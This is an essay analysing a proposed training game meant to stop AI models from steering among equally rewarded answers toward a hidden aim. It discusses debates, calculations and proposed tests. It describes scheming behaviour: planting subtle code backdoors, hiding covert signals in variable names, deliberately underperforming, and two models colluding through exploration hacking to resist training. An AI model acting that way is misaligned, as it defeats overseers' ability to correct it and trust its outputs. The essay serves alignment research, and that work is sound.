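Training with a game may also be harder than training with a bonus. Eysenbach and Levine compared the two on a problem with five options and noisy rewards. Maximum-entropy training converged to the strategy with the best worst-case reward. They also tried fictitious play, a standard way of solving games in which each side responds to the other's average past behaviour. It failed unless they gave it the rewards of all five options in every round, including those it hadn't chosen. The result gives some reason for caution, though their game differs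 from Pfau and Irving's and has only five options. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a list of open problems, includes "diversity games" among the methods that researchers have yet to test for unexploitable search.

Pfau and Irving concede that their equilibrium argument "leaves much to be desired". With unlimited computation, Alice randomises over everything the reward doesn't determine, which is the maximum-entropy optimum. A perfectly trained GFlowNet would choose in exactly the same way when every reward is either 0 or 1. The equilibrium also has the maximum-entropy optimum's faults, such as its bias towards programs that can be written in many ways. Any advantage over an entropy bonus has to come from how the game behaves when Alice and Bob can't compute the equilibrium.

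## Whether the game could work with real models

Pfau and Irving's main hope for making the game work with real models is to give Bob far fewer classifiers to choose from. They suggest limiting him to those that a short prompt can define. Bob writes a prompt such as "use recursion", and a base model (a language model trained only to predict text) calculates how likely Alice's answer is with and without it. If the prompt makes her answer less likely, it counts as evil. Otherwise, Bob accepts it.

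Suppose the base model gives a very short program a probability of 0.02 without the prompt and 0.05 with it. Bob accepts that program because the prompt makes it more likely. Longer programs have far smaller probabilities, but only the direction of the change matters. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 with or without the prompt, so a prompt that lowers some of them must raise others and cannot label every answer evil.

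This version is also easier to train. If Bob had to read Alice's answer and judge in words whether it was evil, the two models would need training over several turns of dialogue, which is difficult. With prompts, the base model only has to score each answer twice.

### How much smaller the game becomes

There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible answers of 1,024 bits, or about 10³⁰⁸. Pfau and Irving hope that prompt length need only grow with the logarithm of the answer's length, so the prompts here would be 10 bits long. Bob would then have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classifiers, few enough to try every one on a sample of Alice's answers. Pfau and Irving expect training to converge exponentially faster than it would with an entropy bonus over tokens, though they don't prove it.

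Alice saves effort by ignoring differences that don't affect safety. In the version of the eight-program example with 40 bits of variable names, there are about a trillion ways to name the variables, and almost none has a short description. Bob can't punish Alice for always using the same names, so she has no reason to vary them.

But 10 bits is only about one long word of English, which carries roughly one bit per letter by Claude Shannon's estimate. One of Pfau's example prompts, "Your solution must draw on paper X", would take perhaps 30 bits. That allows about a billion classifiers, which is far fewer than 10³⁰⁸ but too many for Bob to try them all on every request.

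The approach works only if short prompts can pick out every dangerous property. For a prompt such as "Leave a way into the company's servers" to do this, the base model has to recognise such an opening in a program, and the prompt's effect on the few relevant tokens has to outweigh its effect on all the others. Suppose a program has 2,000 tokens and the opening takes up five of them. If the prompt makes each of those five tokens four times as likely, that adds 10 bits in favour of accepting the program. If it also makes the other tokens less likely by an average of 0.01 bits each, that subtracts about 20 bits. Bob's classifier would then reject the program even though it has the flaw he asked for.

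The short-prompt game is a worse fit for covert signals, which Pfau and Irving list among the harms they want to prevent. To save effort, the game doesn't cover variable names, whitespace and comments, but these are good places to hide a message. Alice could play the game perfectly and still send 40 bits in the variable names of every program.

Pfau and Irving also mention a more theoretical option, which is to limit Bob to classifiers that a circuit of restricted size can compute. This would cover a language model with longer prompts. They say they are unsure whether the game works well under limits on computation and data.

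### Bob can also ask for flaws

Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed the penalty for departing from what a person would write, thinks that narrowing the classifiers ruins the game. If a short prompt is enough to request a sound program, another is enough to request a flawed one. Alice would then lose every round if she always delivered sound programs, because Bob would request a flawed program and deliver one that scores just as well.

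With only these two prompts, the game is matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Let p be the probability that Alice delivers a sound program. She wins with probability p when Bob asks for "sound" and 1 − p when he asks for "flawed". She can guarantee only the smaller of these probabilities, which is largest when p is 1/2.

Training would therefore push an honest Alice to deliver flawed programs half the time. If 99 out of 100 passing programs are sound, choosing uniformly among them would produce a flawed one only 1% of the time. Greenblatt couldn't see how to get the rate of flawed programs from half to almost none, and said the proposal "feels sunk to me". If developers have measures that tend to go with harmless answers, he would rather they rewarded answers directly on those measures, without a game.

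Pfau first replied that ideal sampling would almost always give good answers, so an Alice who is always good is already close to equilibrium. Greenblatt pointed out that this relies on the maximum-entropy optimum, which the short prompts were meant to replace. Pfau agreed that the restricted game is significantly different, but argued that Bob does better with finer classifiers and so has little use for one as coarse as "sound". Since most fine-grained prompts have nothing to do with safety, Bob would mostly pick those against an honest Alice, and she would learn to vary the structure of her programs.

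The game works better when Bob has more prompts that pick out different groups of sound programs, as a small calculation (not Pfau's) shows. Suppose Bob has nine such prompts and a tenth that picks out the flawed programs, and no program satisfies two prompts. Alice does best by satisfying each prompt a tenth of the time, so 10% of her programs are flawed. Bob never asks just for a sound program, because Alice would win 90% of those rounds. If he had 99 prompts for sound programs, the flawed share would fall to 1%.

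Suppose instead that the nine prompts name nine designs, any of which can contain the flaw that serves S, and that Bob can also ask for "sound" or "flawed". He can always ask for the design Alice uses least, so she can't guarantee more than one win in nine. She can reach that rate by using the designs equally often and putting the flaw in eight programs out of nine. She then wins one round in nine when Bob asks for a design or for "sound", and eight in nine when he asks for "flawed". Alice can therefore serve S almost 90% of the time without lowering her guaranteed win rate. If Bob can combine his requests, as in "design 3, without the flaw", there are 18 combinations and Alice has to produce them equally often. Half of her programs are then flawed, which matches Greenblatt's figure.

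This matters because Pfau argued, heuristically, that a scheming Alice could put a weight of at most v* on any hidden aim, where v* is her win rate at equilibrium. He assumed her possible aims are hard to satisfy together without losing visible reward. The bound fails in the example with nine designs, where v* is 1/9 but the weight on S can be 8/9. It holds if S is one of exactly 1/v* mutually exclusive prompts, as in the example with ten prompts.

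Pfau also saw an asymmetry between evil prompts and their opposites. One program can avoid ten flaws at once, but a program with all ten would probably look bad enough to lose reward. This stops Alice from serving every hidden aim with the same program, but it doesn't make her honest. Suppose Bob can ask for any one of ten flaws or for its absence, and Alice can include only one flaw at a time. A sound program satisfies all ten requests for an absence, so Bob gains more by asking for flaws. Alice's best strategy is then to deliver each flaw a tenth of the time and never deliver a sound program.

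### Three levels of safety

Whether that outcome is acceptable depends on what the game is supposed to achieve. Pfau distinguished three levels, from weakest to strongest:

1. **No mode collapse.** Alice's answers have to cover almost all the reasonable approaches to a task. This assumes it is enough for her to satisfy almost every one of Bob's prompts some of the time.
2. **Low correlation across side objectives.** Alice may plant a flaw every time, but she has to spread her flaws over all the possible hidden aims. The assumption now has to hold for every dangerous prompt, including the rare ones.
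3. **Few bad answers at all.** Bob needs many more prompts that no bad answer can satisfy, so that the prompts themselves enforce good behaviour.

Pfau thought avoiding mode collapse and keeping correlation low might not be too hard, because one answer can rarely satisfy many prompts. For instance, if someone asks how to improve a method for attacking their own model, an answer can't draw on every relevant paper. He doubted the game could keep bad answers rare when the danger is backdoors in code and the classifiers are prompts. He acknowledged that this was essentially Greenblatt's objection.

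Low correlation still helps against plans that need the same flaw many times, as uniform choice does. But over ten requests, the Alice who spreads her choices evenly over ten flaws would serve S at least once 65% of the time, and all ten programs would be flawed. If she had been honest to begin with, the game would have done more harm than good for an aim that needs only one opening.

By the end of the exchange, Pfau had moved partly towards Greenblatt's method. He guessed that the crucial question is how far an imperfectly trained Alice can depart from equilibrium. Limiting this quickly would probably require some view of which answers are dangerous, which he said naturally suggests keeping the AI close to human imitation or another prior believed to be harmless. The game and the penalty can be used together. Greenblatt was also open to combining several heuristics, so long as they favour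 harmless answers.

### Proposed tests

When a commenter asked how close the method was to restraining a mildly superhuman system, Pfau said this was hard to measure but described a test that would make him fairly confident. Researchers would first train a model to imitate code with vulnerabilities, then train it on the game. The method would pass if the rate of vulnerable code returned to its original level in a number of training steps roughly proportional to the number of bad examples.

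For example, suppose a model normally writes vulnerable code 5% of the time, and 10,000 bad examples raise that to 60%. If the game brings it back to 5% in 30,000 steps, then undoing the effect of 20,000 bad examples should take about 60,000 steps. If the number of steps grew much faster than the number of bad examples, a determined attacker could do damage that would take too many steps to undo.

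Returning to baseline is a modest goal, since the baseline includes all the vulnerabilities the model writes by accident. Running the game on the original model as well could settle part of the dispute with Greenblatt. If he is right, that model's rate of vulnerable code should rise above 5%, so researchers could see the effect without a misaligned model.

*An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning* mentions earlier experiments on password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. With answers of about a hundred tokens, training on one to four demonstrations of correct behaviour removed most of the deliberate failures. Even a linear number of steps looks slow compared with supervised training on so few examples. But the researchers knew that the demonstrated answers were good, and the game is meant to work without that knowledge.

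UK AISI's alignment research agenda, also from May 2025, describes a stricter way to test alignment methods in general. A red team gives a model a misaligned goal, using any data and training methods within a compute limit. Other researchers then apply the alignment method without knowing what the red team did, and measure how much of the planted behaviour survives. This would test unexploitable search better than vulnerable code alone, because the method is supposed to work against an S the overseer doesn't know. The agenda also calls for datasets that pair a task with a hidden adversarial objective. Researchers could use them to compare the game with GFlowNets, entropy bonuses and KL penalties.

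In August 2025, AISI listed a red-team protocol, a simple benchmark and that same comparison of methods as topics on which it knew of no earlier work. The benchmark by d'Aliberti and colleagues has since made variety easier to measure, but it counts different solutions and doesn't test whether a model is choosing among them to pursue a hidden aim.

UK AISI also asks whether someone could prove that a system makes no "use" of its free parameters, meaning that it picks arbitrarily among equally good options. An arbitrary choice can still be predictable. For example, an AI that always delivers the first passing program in alphabetical order makes no use of its freedom. If that program happens to be the one that serves S, the AI's answers are identical to those of an AI pursuing S. A proof would therefore have to be based on how the system chooses, or how training produced it, because the answers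 alone can't distinguish the two AIs.

### What researchers have tried

Pfau and Irving said in their post that they would soon publish a possible evaluation protocol and datasets. Neither these nor a test of the game seems to have appeared by December 2026, though a small project could easily have gone unnoticed.

In the comments, Greenblatt pointed to early experiments by Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher. They are probably the ones in *Best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*, which tested how much harm an adversary can do by choosing among answers that look almost equally good. A language model wrote many solutions to each mathematics problem, and a weak reward model scored them. The adversary then picked the solution with the highest value of

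(1 − ε)R_weak − εR_strong

Here R_strong comes from a model better at telling correct reasoning from incorrect, and ε sets how much the adversary favours bad reasoning. Suppose the weak model gives a correct solution 0.900 and an incorrect one 0.895, while the strong model gives them 0.9 and 0.2. With ε at 0.01, the adversary picks the incorrect solution and loses only 0.005 in reward from the weak model.

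In the experiment, even a very small ε greatly reduced the share of correct answers before the weak reward fell noticeably. This supports the claim that near-ties leave room for sabotage. The experiment provides little evidence about the remedy, since the model that wrote the solutions was not trained against these rewards or made to randomise. The adversary also only had to choose among existing solutions. According to the write-up, it would probably be harder for a model to produce subtly bad reasoning itself.

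### If Alice and Bob collude

The game also assumes that Bob wants to win. Pfau and Irving warn that if he and Alice share misaligned goals, they might collude through exploration hacking, with each avoiding moves that would cause training to change them. This concern is realistic if both players start as copies of the same model.

Suppose Alice always delivers program 8, which serves S, and Bob only writes prompts that accept it. Bob loses every round, but training may not correct him. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones. If Bob makes 16 attempts and loses with all of them, every attempt has the same reward, so none is reinforced. Alice wins every time, so training doesn't correct her either. The two can stay like this for as long as Bob never happens to write a prompt that beats her.

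Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that a model can resist training in this way. They fine-tuned language models to deliberately underperform on certain biosecurity or AI research tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the hidden abilities. Some of the models kept their scores low throughout and still performed well on related tasks. Current frontier models, which had no such fine-tuning, sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back exploration when they had enough information about their training. They did so more often when they picked up that information from their surroundings than when the developers' instructions contained it. Jang and colleagues think these models are limited mainly by their inclination to act on such plans, since they can already reason about them.

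The study used single models that researchers had taught to resist, so it doesn't show that two players would coordinate without being taught. Monitors could detect the resistance by reading the models' reasoning or only their actions, and adding noise to the models' weights could also reveal it. Supervised training on harmless examples quickly brought the hidden abilities back. Such training could work for Bob, because people can write prompts for him to imitate, but it is less useful for Alice, whose developers may have no examples they know to be sound.

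As another check, AISI suggests freezing one player and continuing to train its opponent. If a further-trained Bob soon starts beating a frozen Alice, the earlier Bob was missing something, deliberately or not. If he doesn't, Alice may be unpredictable, or the new Bob may be avoiding the same prompts. Developers could remove this doubt by trying every prompt themselves, without a trained Bob, if there were only 1,024, but with a billion they would have to rely on a model to search.

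### Errors that repeat across many results

Pfau had in mind the case of AI systems doing AI research, and he and Irving returned to it in a 2026 paper with Bowkis and Buhl. They argue that automated alignment research can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets errors through, and that those errors may be correlated. Suppose each of 100 results has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that more than five are wrong is about one in 2,000. If they all come from one shared mistake, there is a 1% chance that all 100 are wrong, and comparing the results won't reveal the mistake.

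Unexploitable search could break such a correlation if the correlation comes from an AI's preference among answers that score equally well, but not if it comes from an error the judges share. If the judges consistently score a mistaken method higher than the sound ones, the sound methods are no longer among the top answers, and even an Alice who randomises perfectly will choose among versions of the same mistake.
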